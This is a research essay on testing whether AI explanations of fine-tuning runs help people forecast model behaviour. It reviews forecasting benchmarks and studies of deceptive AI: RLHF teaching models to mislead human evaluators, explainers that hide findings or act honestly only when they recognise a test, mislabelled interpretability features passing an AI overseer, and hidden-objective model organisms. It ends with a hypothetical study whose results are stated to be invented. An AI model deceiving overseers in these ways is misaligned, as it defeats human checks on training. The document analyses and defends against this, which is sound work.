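| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44% | 100% |

The predictive gain from the description was 57 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 56 for Opus 5. The description included what the engineers had done but not the result, so the models had to infer that a model that can no longer adjust its embeddings will probably learn less.

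However, a rule that never picks the run with a described change also gets all 36 pairs right. The pairs repeat one code change under different settings and random seeds, so they all test the same prediction. Accurately forecasting the size of the effect is better evidence of knowledge, because the rule doesn't give a size. GPT-5.6 Sol forecast that freezing the embeddings would raise the final loss by 0.098, and the actual increase was 0.116.

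In 33 pairs of the same runs, the two runs differed only in the length of the cooldown, the final stretch in which the learning rate falls towards zero. Given the settings and the early curve, GPT-5.6 Sol picked the better run in 24% of these pairs. Guessing would be right about half the time, so this score suggests that the model was mistaken about whether a longer cooldown helps or hurts. Opus 5 was right 77% of the time.

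This design also suits explanations of training. Suppose the company starts two identical fine-tuning runs and, halfway through, adds medical conversations to one of them. A reader who sees only the results from the first half can't tell the runs apart. If an explanation of what the added data teaches lets her predict which model will flatter the woman with the tablets, and by how much, she must have combined the explanation with some knowledge of training. Some of the added datasets would need to reduce flattery, or she could succeed by always predicting an increase.

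Showing a model similar earlier runs helped more than letting it work as an agent. When Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of the three most similar runs in a database of 1,726, its error on loss curves fell by 39%. Three random runs made no clear difference. Letting the models work as agents, with Python and in some cases a literature search, raised their skill by at most 0.11 and cost roughly 2 to 18 times as much as a single answer. A manager might likewise learn more from an explanation shown with the outcomes of three similar runs than from another hour with the explanation alone.

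### Which of two methods will score higher

Zhao and colleagues' main comparison includes no people, but *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) compares a model with human experts. The task is a forecast that researchers make whenever they choose what to work on. The forecaster reads a research goal, such as getting past a chatbot's safety training, and descriptions of two methods, then predicts which method won on more of the benchmarks in the published paper.

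The system is GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on 6,000 pairs of methods with known results. It also searches for earlier papers and summarises them. The main test has 1,585 pairs, each with at least one method published after GPT-4.1's training data ends, and the system got 77% right.

For the human comparison, Wen and colleagues chose 45 pairs on five topics in language processing and recruited five researchers for each topic. The 25 researchers spent about nine minutes on each pair, and 68% of them had published on their assigned topic.

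| Forecaster | Correct out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| The best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards | 27 | 60.0% |
| The system | 29 | 64.4% |

The system beat the experts by only seven pairs, which Wen and colleagues call a large margin. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 10 points, so the gap of 15.5 points is about 1.5 standard errors. The experts' true accuracy on questions like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. The evidence that the system can do the task is much stronger than the evidence that it beats experts, because its 77% score comes from many more pairs.

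The experts didn't agree much either. Each expert's answer matched the majority vote 75.1% of the time, but five people tossing coins would match their own majority about 69% of the time, because each person's vote counts towards it. Wen and colleagues compare the experts' level of agreement to that between conference reviewers. They also report that a method with more complicated mathematics often misled people when it didn't work.

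GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% before fine-tuning, close to the experts' 48.9%. The system's advantage came from fine-tuning on 6,000 pairs with the answers supplied. The experts had years of research experience but hadn't practiced on such pairs, so the result doesn't show how well people could learn to do this.

Wen and colleagues asked the experts each question once. They asked the system each question twice, with the methods in the opposite order the second time, and counted an inconsistent pair of answers as wrong, which made the comparison harder on the system in this respect. Two independent coin tosses would score 25% under this rule, so 51.9% is not necessarily the same as guessing.

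A system can also score well by exploiting superficial cues. When Wen and colleagues added the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing methods, their system's accuracy held up. They then had a language model propose features that might reveal the winner, and kept 289 of them. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when the feature favoured the winning method and 68.5% when it didn't. So it relied on such features to some extent, but it usually chose correctly without them.

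The system might also have picked up results that were circulating before publication. To rule this out, Wen and colleagues tested it on unpublished ideas for new prompting methods. A language model had written half of the ideas and human researchers the other half, and other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one. The system was right on 21 of 33 comparisons (63.6%), which is encouraging but only about 1.6 standard errors above 50%. Each comparison was between a new idea and an existing baseline. Wen and colleagues don't report how often the baseline won, so always choosing it might have done as well.

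Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, narrowed the question to one benchmark at a time. They built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model than GPT-4.1. They also tried several training methods to make it give reasons. The last two versions of Qwen3-8B in the table were trained first on examples of written reasoning and then with different forms of reinforcement learning. The scoring likewise requires a model to give the same answer when the order of the pair is swapped.

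| Forecaster | Language benchmarks | Other fields | Reasons it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained on outcomes only | 77.1% | 45.7% | None |
| Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning only | 72.7% | 46.0% | Stopped giving reasons during training |
| Qwen3-8B, examples then DAPO | 71.4% | 48.4% | Coherent |
| Qwen3-8B, examples then Dr. GRPO | 71.4% | 49.1% | Often superficial |
| GPT-5, no extra training | 61.1% | 46.0% | – |

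The version that gave no reasons was the most accurate on language benchmarks. The version that gave superficial reasons sometimes preferred a method because it was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. It still did best on other fields, such as speech synthesis, and on a set of pairs that Wen and colleagues supplied, where it scored 67.5%. Mule and colleagues compare this with 51.4% for GPT-4.1 before fine-tuning. The fairer comparison is with the fine-tuned system's 77%, although the two sets of pairs differed slightly.

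Wen and colleagues found a more severe version of the same problem. GPT-4.1 reached 77.0% accuracy when fine-tuned on outcomes alone, but only 48.0% when fine-tuned on its own written reasoning, filtered to keep only reasoning that reached the right answer. In both studies, the forecaster that was most accurate on the main test could explain the least to a person.

### Whether people can rely on a better forecaster

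If a model forecasts training better than experts do, a company might follow its forecasts. A manager who overrules the model whenever she disagrees with it will usually make the decisions worse. Suppose the model chooses correctly between two methods in 64 of 100 cases, and she reverses 20 of its choices at random. She will spoil about 13 correct choices and fix about 7 wrong ones, leaving about 58 correct. Feeling that she understands the topic doesn't make her judgment reliable, since the experts in Wen and colleagues' study did no better than chance on topics they knew well.

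On this view, she needs the forecaster's track record and can do without an explanation. The record can be detailed. In Zhao and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Sol forecast a range for the final result of each of 308 runs with 80% confidence, and 80% of the results fell inside their ranges. Outside testing can also find weaknesses missing from the forecaster's own output. Mule and colleagues' most accurate model was right 84.9% of the time when the newer method won but only 69.7% when the older one did. A manager who knows this can be more careful when the model favours the newer method, even though it gives no reasons.

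The opposing view is that people need explanations more as forecasters improve, because a good average hides the cases in which the forecaster fails. Some of those cases are easy to recognise, since anyone can see that a question is about speech synthesis and look up the lower score for other fields. (The drop there is hard to interpret, because GPT-5's accuracy fell too, which suggests that the questions were harder.) But a run that is about to fail can look much like a healthy one, and a forecaster's track record is weak evidence of how well it will predict a method unlike any that came before. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues point out that a model can't forecast designs that nobody has run by recalling similar results, so it has to work from the mechanism. Forecasts for these designs would also save the most wasted effort.

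Wen and colleagues accept part of this. They call their system a black box and say it is of little use for working with people, except to decide which ideas to try first.

But when the choice is between two methods, an explanation improves on simply relying on the forecaster only if the forecaster is wrong in more than half of the cases where the explanation leads the manager to overrule it. Suppose she reverses 20 of the 100 choices, and the forecaster was right on only 8 of those. The number of correct choices rises from 64 to 68. If the forecaster was right on 12 of them, the number falls to 60, even though the explanation picked out cases that were harder than average.

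One result suggests that a forecaster's reasons can help people spot its errors. Zhao and colleagues classified the reasons that language models gave for 90 alarms about failing runs. The models cited the run's settings in 77% of the false alarms and 50% of the correct early ones. For the correct early alarms, they more often cited the shape of the curve. If half of all alarms were false, about 61% of those where the model cited the settings would be false, compared with about 32% of the rest. An engineer could use this difference to decide which runs to inspect first, but she would have to find it by comparing the reasons for many alarms with what happened to the runs.

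Mule and colleagues found that the quality of a model's reasons was a poor guide to its accuracy, which is evidence against the claim that explanations make reliance on forecasts safer. Karvonen and colleagues also found that confident but faulty explanations led strong simulators to abandon correct predictions. None of the three forecasting studies tested whether people given explanations catch more forecast errors than people given forecasts alone, so the claim remains untested here.

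Good forecasts don't always lead to better decisions, either. Zhao and colleagues replayed groups of past runs and compared ways of choosing which ones to continue after the first 20%. On pretraining, continuing only the run that GPT-5.6 Sol ranked highest gave a nearly optimal final loss. Keeping enough of the current leaders to do equally well took more compute; GPT-5.6 Sol's choice used 33.5% less on one set of runs and 42.6% less on another. On fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, choosing runs by its forecasts was no better than keeping the current leaders. When a quarter of the runs were kept, the language models' choices beat the current leaders in 26 comparisons, tied in 366 and lost in 141. A company should therefore compare any forecaster with the simplest rule it could use instead, as well as with its experts.

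Relying on a forecaster is most reasonable where its mistakes do little harm and soon become visible. If it picks the wrong method, the company wastes some compute, finds out from the benchmark, and can add the result to the forecaster's record. But if it fails to predict a misbehaviour, the company may never find out, because it may never test for that behaviour. If a system with an excellent record on loss curves predicts that the flattery run will go smoothly, the prediction may be right about the loss but be no guide to what the model will tell the woman with the tablets.

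## Detecting deliberately misleading explanations

A company can also miss misbehaviour because the AI system that explained the training run left it out or described it falsely. An explanation is misleading if it is written in a way that gives its reader a false expectation of the subject model, whether or not anybody intended that. Suppose the flattery-trained model now congratulates people who stop taking their medication, and an explainer reports: "The model learned to flatter people about business. Its medical advice has not changed." A manager who believes this will expect the model to give the woman with the tablets sound advice, and probably won't check.

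### Three origins of the same false sentence

The explainer may have made an honest error. Perhaps it tried ten medical questions, none of them about stopping treatment. Models make such errors even when explaining their own decisions. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) asked models to explain a decision by giving a change to the input that would alter it. The changes they gave tended to be either too small to alter the decision or so large that a reader learned little from them.

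The false sentence may also come from training that rewards whatever readers approve of. If readers rate reassuring, specific reports highly, training makes the explainer more likely to write them, even if nobody wants it to mislead.

The explainer may instead have found that the medical advice changed and written the sentence to hide it. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) uses "deception" only for deliberate attempts like this to create a false belief, not for merely saying something false. OpenAI's report on its o1 model, quoted in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, also counts knowingly "omitting crucial information that could lead them to have a false belief", so an explanation can be deceptive without containing a false statement. Lermen, Dziemian and Pérez-Campanero Antolín (2025), in *Deceptive Automated Interpretability*,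 found that models told to mislabel features kept high explanation scores and passed an AI overseer's checks.

A prediction test can't distinguish the three cases. If explainers with these different histories write the same two sentences, the manager will make the same predictions and get the same score. Her wrong answer about the tablets shows that the explanation misled her, but not why.

That is enough for her decision about this model, but what the company does next depends on why the explanation was misleading. An explainer that made an honest error needs to run more tests, and one that learned to please its readers needs a different reward. One that means to deceive may explain accurately whenever it recognises a test, so its past scores are weak evidence of how it will explain the next run.

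To investigate where misleading explanations come from, researchers have to vary the explainer's circumstances. They could ask it to explain two similar training runs and, for only one of them, tell it that bad findings will stop the release. Honest errors should be about equally common in both. They could also look for the effect of approval training by comparing the explainer's reports from before and after it.

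### Training on approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a before-and-after comparison of this kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people's ratings determine the reward. Ratings are slow to collect, so developers usually train a second network, the reward model, to predict them.

In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a long story and argued for its answer. Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one based on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. In the other task, a model wrote programs and earned a reward when they passed the benchmark's two easiest tests. The team had found that people checking programs also relied on a few simple tests.

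Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, with the story in front of them. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Neither group knew whether the output came from before or after the reinforcement learning.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before | Wrong outputs that people accepted, after |
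|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model's wrong programs were harder to read. Some passed every test the evaluator wrote, while the original model's wrong programs usually failed the first one. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

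The experiment is now much weaker evidence about ordinary training than it first seemed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions had no answer in the remaining text. The reward model never saw the story. The model in training therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and it got no extra reward when it did.

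Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but used a newer language model and full stories, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model. In another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they say they would be somewhat surprised if the flaws they found explained most of the programming result. In a reply included in that version, the original team argues that cutting long inputs is common practice and that the uninformed reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long text.

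The reply is partly right about explanations of training. A manager who rates an account of a fine-tuning run can judge how it sounds but usually can't check it, much like the reward model that had no access to the story. But an explainer that has examined the run has more information than the model Wen and colleagues trained, and could earn approval by explaining the run accurately. Neither team tested a well-informed writer with an uninformed judge, which is the combination a company would have.

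*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) studied a more extreme incentive, rewarding a model only for how far it moved a receiver's belief. With a stubborn receiver, the average shift Qwen3-8B produced rose from 0.37 to 0.86. The models also fabricated more claims and used more coercive language. A company wouldn't choose this reward for an explainer, but it might reward high ratings on "How well do you understand the run now?", which can also rise without the reader learning anything true.

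### How people respond to deceptive explanations

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) measured how AI-written explanations affect beliefs about news headlines. GPT-3 wrote an honest and a deceptive explanation for each of 28 headlines by completing "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because". The 589 participants each rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from the AI, and could then change their rating. For about half the participants, the feedback was only the AI's verdict. The rest also saw an explanation.

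False verdicts alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This result is less convincing because they hadn't preregistered the comparison and honest explanations may have had less room to change ratings. Someone who rates a true headline at 4 can raise that rating by only one point but lower it by three. The analysis also assumed independent errors, although each person gave 20 ratings and everyone judged headlines from the same small set, so the analysis probably overstates the certainty of all these results.

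Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were not clearly less affected by the deception. But in an earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), explanations were 0.35 points less effective at promoting false headlines when their logic did not support their verdict. A careful manager might likewise reject "All the training conversations are about business, so the medical advice has not changed". But she would find no logical fault in "I asked 200 medical questions before and after the run, and the answers were the same", even if the explainer had made up the test.

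A more skilled persuader can do more good or more harm, depending on whether it is truthful. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people answered quiz questions while a persuader steered them towards right or wrong answers. The odds of a correct answer were about 2.5 times as high under truthful persuasion as under deceptive when the persuader was human, and about 4.6 times as high when it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

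People also struggle to learn which assistants deserve trust if nobody tells them the outcomes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 144 psychology students received no feedback, and assistants that had been more helpful in the past were not more persuasive. In a similar experiment with feedback after each conversation, students came to rely on better and worse assistants to different degrees. A manager who reads 50 reports and never sees how the models behaved may therefore trust a poor explainer as much as a good one.

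These experiments measured belief in headlines and quiz answers, so they don't show how much a deceptive explanation would worsen predictions about a model. Trust ratings wouldn't show it either, because a person could report high trust and still predict the model correctly. *When AI Persuades* (2026) compares correct, validly explained answers with wrong answers justified in the same format, but it counts an attack as successful when people report high trust.

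### Looking for signs of deception

In *Deceptive AI Explanations*, Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020) tested whether people and software can spot deception from a system's decisions and explanations. People saw film reviews, each with a verdict of positive or negative and with the words that supposedly led to that verdict highlighted. In the deceptive cases, the researchers reversed the classifier's verdict and highlighted words that supported the reversed one.

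The researchers excluded participants who rushed or always gave the same answer, which left 140 of the 200. These participants rated how much they agreed that the verdict was correct on a scale from 1 to 5, averaging 3.74 for the honest cases and 3.58 for the deceptive ones. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.008), but it is tiny, especially since participants could check a verdict by reading the review.

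Software did better when the deception was strong. Detectors trained on labelled examples were more than 90% accurate once the deception passed a certain strength, but they rarely exceeded 60% on slight deception, where guessing would give 50%. They also needed examples of the kind of deception they were meant to detect.

Schneider and colleagues therefore built a method that needs no labelled examples of deception. It trains 35 stand-in models to imitate the suspect system's decisions, explains each stand-in's decisions with a trusted technique, and checks whether the suspect system's explanations are unusually far from theirs. The method reliably detected even small omissions, in which an explanation hides the influence of certain words. Omitting one important word is easier to detect than omitting several minor ones because the method squares the differences between explanations, so one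 omission of size 2 adds 4 to the total, while two of size 1 add 2.

They also prove that no method can detect every lie from decisions and explanations alone. If a system always calls cats dogs, and always gives the reasons for "dog", someone who doesn't know what either animal looks like can't detect the lie. Similarly, if an explainer consistently described flattery as "warm encouragement", nobody could detect it without reading the model's replies. This strongly supports their recommendation that the law give auditors access to the model itself.

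### Checks that do not rely on the explainer

A company can design its tests so that the explainer has little control over the result. Each of the following precautions catches a different failure, so a company needs more than one.

Someone other than the explainer should choose the test cases. An explainer that supplies its own questions can fill the test with questions about restaurants and leave out medicine. It might do this without intending to mislead, because it is likely to think of cases it has already examined. The choice of questions affects the result, as it did with Hong and Roth's follow-up questions. The explainer should also finish its report before anyone picks the questions, so that it can't tailor the report to them.

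A second explainer, working separately, can catch mistakes that only the first makes. Suppose each has a 20% chance of missing the medical flattery. Both will miss it only 4% of the time if their misses are independent, but could miss it up to 20% of the time if they tend to fail on the same cases, perhaps because they learned from similar data. Two explainers built on different models are therefore more useful than two copies of the same one.

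When two reports disagree, the company should test the point on which they differ rather than choose the more convincing report, since two fluent accounts can differ only in the detail that matters. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that one way of prompting models made their self-explanations more like human reasoning but less faithful to their decisions. The simulator should also be a different model from the explainer, as with neuron labels.

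Mixing in runs with known answers shows how often the whole review process misses a fault. Suppose a company plants faults in 30 models and gives its reviewers reports that omit them. If the reviewers miss six, the estimated miss rate is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 39%. If they miss none, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%. The reviewers also need honest reports on models without planted faults, or they could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

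Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a model that could be used in such a test (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). It exploits biases in a reward model and hides that it does so. They based it on an earlier model, which had a hidden objective and which four human teams had investigated in an exercise.

The answer key has to be right. In Danry and colleagues' earlier version, one trivia item marks the statement that an aeroplane's black box is black as true and labels the correct explanation, that the box is bright orange, as deceptive.

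A low miss rate on planted changes may also not hold for real ones, because planted changes are often easier to find. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. An earlier version had separated good code from deliberately planted bad code almost perfectly (AUROC 0.993), but on the misleading programs from their own training, the detector was little better than guessing. The miss rate on planted faults is therefore best treated as a minimum for the miss rate on real ones. The explainer must also be unable to tell which runs are planted, or it could be honest about those and misleading about the rest.

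Interventions on the model catch false claims about causes, including claims that happen to produce correct predictions. If the explanation is that the flattery depends on the subject being business, researchers can test it with pairs of messages that differ only in subject. Schneider and colleagues prove that if two inputs differ in a single attribute and the decisions differ, that attribute mattered, even if the explanation omitted it.

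In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), GPT-4o answered a question about two people. Their genders and social identities had large measured effects on the answer, but the model's explanations never mentioned either as an influence, so a reader who had only the explanations could not have known about these effects. The omission may have been an honest error, since the intervention used to measure the effects shows what the answer depended on but not why the explanations left it out.

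### What the explanation leaves out

Omission is the hardest failure to catch because an incomplete explanation can be correct about almost everything. Suppose the flattery-trained model gives dangerous medical encouragement on one input in 1,000. A reader whose explanation omits this but is otherwise perfect will predict 99.9% of random cases correctly. If the model answers a million messages a day, the omitted behaviour will occur in about 1,000 of them.

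If p is the share of inputs on which the behaviour occurs, the chance of meeting it at least once in n random cases is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1/1,000, the chances are:

| Random test cases | Chance of meeting the behaviour at least once |
|---|---|
| 40 | 4% |
| 200 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

For a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, a test needs about 3/p cases, where p is the fraction of cases in which the behaviour occurs. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 cases would take about 30,000, far more than any group of managers could work through.

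Even the score on a test with 3,000 cases might not reveal the problem. Suppose the manager makes mistakes on 10% of ordinary cases. She would get about 300 wrong, give or take 16 by chance, so three more errors would not be noticeable. Somebody would have to read the individual failures and notice that a few were much more dangerous than the others.

Targeting the test cases greatly reduces the number needed to find a problem. If the model gives dangerous encouragement on one in five questions about stopping medication, 14 such questions are enough for a 95% chance of seeing it. The company can target subjects where a mistake would do most harm, subjects on which two explainers disagree, and subjects missing from the explanation. It still needs some random cases to estimate how common a behaviour is, because the rate on all messages can't be inferred from a 20% failure rate on medication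 questions.

The company can also make omissions easier to test by requiring the explainer to answer questions about subjects it did not choose. Every explanation of a model with billions of weights leaves most things out, and Schneider and colleagues acknowledge a grey area between deception and simplification. If the explainer writes only that "the model learned to flatter people about business", it is hard to fault it for leaving out medicine. But if it has to say whether the model's advice about medication changed and falsely answers "no", one clear counterexample is enough to show that the answer is wrong.

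This works only for subjects the tester thinks to ask about. Goel and colleagues' models, which brought up their trained topic only after a code, would probably pass a test made up of random or medical questions, however many it included. A tester would need a clue from the training data or from inside the model to find such a trigger, and an explanation written to hide the trigger would omit that clue too.

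## Designing a prediction test for human researchers

The forecasting studies tested language models, or people who had no explanation to read, so they don't show whether an AI's explanation helps a researcher predict a training run. The study described here would test that directly. Nobody has run it, and its example results are invented. Machine-learning researchers would each forecast 20 fine-tuning runs, and a random draw would decide what kind of explanation they read alongside the data.

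In the nearest published experiment, *Predictive Credit*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) used a model as the forecaster. They gave it the description of a planned machine-learning experiment, either alone, with an AI's explanation of that experiment, or with an explanation of a different one. In one of their studies, the experiments altered a small classifier that predicts how chemicals behave in laboratory tests. The forecasting model answered every question twice. The matching explanation reduced the gap between its two answers by 64.5% and the mismatched one by 59.1%, but neither changed the average error much. Explanations might likewise make people more consistent without making them more accurate, so a study needs to check predictions against real outcomes and include a group that reads an explanation of a different run.

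### One question, five conditions

Each question is about one dataset, one starting model and one behaviour. For the flattery run, it could be:

> A developer fine-tunes this chat model on the 1,000 business conversations. Before and after fine-tuning, testers send it the same 200 messages from users who have stopped a prescribed treatment. What is the probability that the share of replies that encourage the user rises by at least 10 percentage points?

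If the share rises from 2% to 19%, the answer is yes. Someone who believes explanation A should give "yes" a low probability, and someone who believes explanation B should give it a high one.

| Condition | What participants receive | Invented accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Data alone | The dataset, the training settings and a description of the starting model | 60% |
| AI explanation | The same, plus an AI's account of what the dataset will teach | 70% |
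| Human explanation | The same, plus a researcher's account | 72% |
| Another run's explanation | The same, plus an AI's account of a different dataset | 65% |
| False explanation | The same, plus the AI's account with one important claim reversed | 52% |

The AI's explanation improves predictions by 10 points, the difference between the first two rows. People who read about another run also gain 5 points, perhaps because any such text reminds them that narrow training can have broad effects. Only the other 5 points come from what the AI wrote about this particular run.

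Experts need this control too. According to the survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), even a meaningless number presented as an explanation can lead AI experts to trust a system too much. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested swapped explanations on language models judging how far off a forecast of household electricity use would be. Accuracy was 45.0% with no explanation, 47.9% with the right one and 45.8% with one for a different week, and these differences could easily be chance. Mean confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90 in the same order. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text alone raises confidence, although the rise with swapped explanations narrowly missed statistical significance. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) used a similar three-way comparison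 with people learning when to claim a state pension. According to Lukassen and colleagues, participants found empty and useful explanations equally satisfying.

The human explanation is the benchmark that Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended. It helps to show whether an AI explanation failed because it was poor or because readers lacked the background to use any explanation. If neither explanation improves forecasts, readers may lack that background, or the questions may be unanswerable from the data. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses a study that included expert-written explanations for this kind of comparison. The AI and the human writers should have the same materials and word limit, and there should be several human writers so that the result doesn't depend on one person's skill.

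Comparing the false explanation with the original shows how much participants rely on the claim that changed. In the invented results, reversing that claim lowers scores by 18 points. Comparing the false explanation with the data alone shows whether a false explanation is worse than none, and here scores are 8 points lower with it. Scores should fall less for participants who check the explanation against the conversations.

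The datasets should come in pairs on the same subject, so that the borrowed explanation is plausible. Participants looking at business conversations would ignore a report on astronomy questions. The flattery data might be paired with 1,000 business conversations in which the assistant flatters only users who sound confident. But the two runs shouldn't be too alike. Ning and colleagues borrowed explanations from the same experiment with a different random seed, and in 27 of 36 pairs the two results moved in the same direction, so an explanation that was right about one would usually have been right about the other.

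### Running the experiments and sealing the results

One person, the custodian, knows the outcomes and has no contact with participants. The study then goes in this order:

1. The AI and the human writers explain each dataset before anyone trains on it.
2. Other people, who have not read the explanations, write the questions.
3. The custodian carries out the fine-tuning runs, measures the answers and seals them.
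4. The custodian selects the questions and prepares the false explanations.
5. Participants read their materials, rate their understanding and give their probabilities.
6. Participants forecast runs on new datasets with no explanation.
7. The custodian reveals the outcomes and tells participants which explanations were false.

Sealing can be as simple as publishing a hash of the results file, a short code that would no longer match if anybody changed the file. Researchers should seal the explanations and the analysis plan too. Ning and colleagues fixed their records of the models' explanations and forecasts before they opened the outcomes. *Predict science to improve science* (2019) gives another reason to record forecasts first, which is that people often say a result isn't surprising once they've seen it. With sealed forecasts, nobody has to argue afterwards about whether a result was surprising,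 as researchers did over the insecure-code experiment.

Outcomes can still leak through the questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows that someone will mark the answer in 2025 can deduce that it is "no", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Similarly, a team that has already seen the flattery run's results might ask about blood-pressure tablets because it saw an effect there, and a shrewd participant could guess that. To prevent this, the question writers finish before the first run.

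The test must exclude runs with public results and close copies of those runs. Any participant who has read about the insecure-code experiment knows what happened, and the AI explainer may know too. A model may also know about events after its stated knowledge cutoff. Paleka and colleagues told a version of GPT-4o, whose official cutoff was October 2023, that its cutoff was November, and it gave the date of a presidential meeting held that November. They note that it may have guessed from earlier news. A model's release date is a much safer limit, so the custodian should start the runs only after the explainer's release. The explainer should also work offline, because search engines often return later material even when the user restricts the dates.

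Participants should say whether they have seen a similar experiment. When Wen and colleagues compared their system with experts, they asked this about each pair of methods and dropped three of the 225 answers because they came from people who had already read about both. The team must set the exclusion rule in advance and apply the same rule in all five conditions.

The custodian also has to balance the answers. In Chen and colleagues' test, only 22% of the possible failures emerged, so a person who always answered "no" would be right 78% of the time. The correct answer to half of the selected questions should be "yes", and participants should know this. Where the results allow, each dataset should supply one "yes" question and one "no" question, which should go to different participants. Otherwise people could do well just by noticing which datasets look harmful, which was most of what Chen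 and colleagues' forecaster did.

Some answers will be wrong because of noise. Chen and colleagues estimate that resampling the models' replies would change 2.2% of their outcomes, including 5.9% of the failures that had emerged. Repeating the fine-tuning could change more outcomes. Before anybody makes a forecast, the custodian should do each fine-tuning run three times and drop any question whose answer varies.

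### Recording and scoring the forecasts

For each run, participants rate from 1 to 7 how well they understand what the training will do, then give a probability. Both are needed because ratings can be a poor guide to how useful an explanation is. Hase and Bansal found no sign that students' ratings of an explanation predicted how much it helped them predict a model's output on altered inputs. Probabilities also show whether an explanation makes people more overconfident.

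The main score is the Brier score. Lower scores are better, so the gain from an explanation is the average score with the data alone minus the average score with the explanation.

Scoring by accuracy would treat forecasts of 55% and 80% as the same answer and give people no reason to report honest probabilities. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting calibration and the logarithmic score as well. They also warn against comparing Brier scores between question sets with different shares of yes answers. Someone who always forecasts the correct base rate b scores b(1 − b) on average, which is 0.25 when half the answers are yes but only 0.0475 when 5% are. Keeping the share of yes answers at half in every condition avoids this problem.

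A prize for the best forecaster would encourage gambling. Many of the questions depend on whether flattery spreads, so a participant who wanted to win could answer 100% to all of them. She would probably lose, but she would have a better chance of coming first than someone who gave careful probabilities. A small payment for each forecast, based on its Brier score, is safer.

### New datasets without an explanation

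After the 20 forecasts, everyone gets ten more datasets, this time without explanations and again without outcomes. One might contain conversations in which an assistant praises students' essays, and the question might be whether the model will also start praising legal mistakes. If people who read the AI's explanations earlier do better on these datasets than the data-alone group, they have learned something they can use without the explanations.

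The new datasets must include some for which a simple rule like "flattery spreads" gives the wrong prediction. Otherwise, a participant who had learned only that rule would appear to understand why flattery spreads. Some datasets could mix flattering replies with blunt ones, for example. Half of the correct answers should again be yes.

Lukassen and colleagues ran a small version of this test on their models. They showed a model five earlier weeks with the correct answers, with or without explanations, then had it judge a sixth week that had no explanation. Accuracy was 40.5% after examples with explanations and 36.4% after examples without, a difference that could be due to chance. Mean confidence was 3.57 in both cases.

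Delaying the outcomes until after this stage probably limits how much people learn from the explanations, because they can't compare them with what happened. But people also learn from outcomes alone, so showing them to everyone could hide what the explanations added. A follow-up study could give half of each group the outcomes first.

### How many people it takes

Suppose the study should be able to detect a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70%. The standard formula for the number of independent forecasts in each condition is

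n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.60, p₂ is 0.70 and p̄ is their average, 0.65. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The result is about 356. The calculation uses accuracy because its variance can be calculated from the percentages alone. For Brier scores, estimating the variance would require a pilot study.

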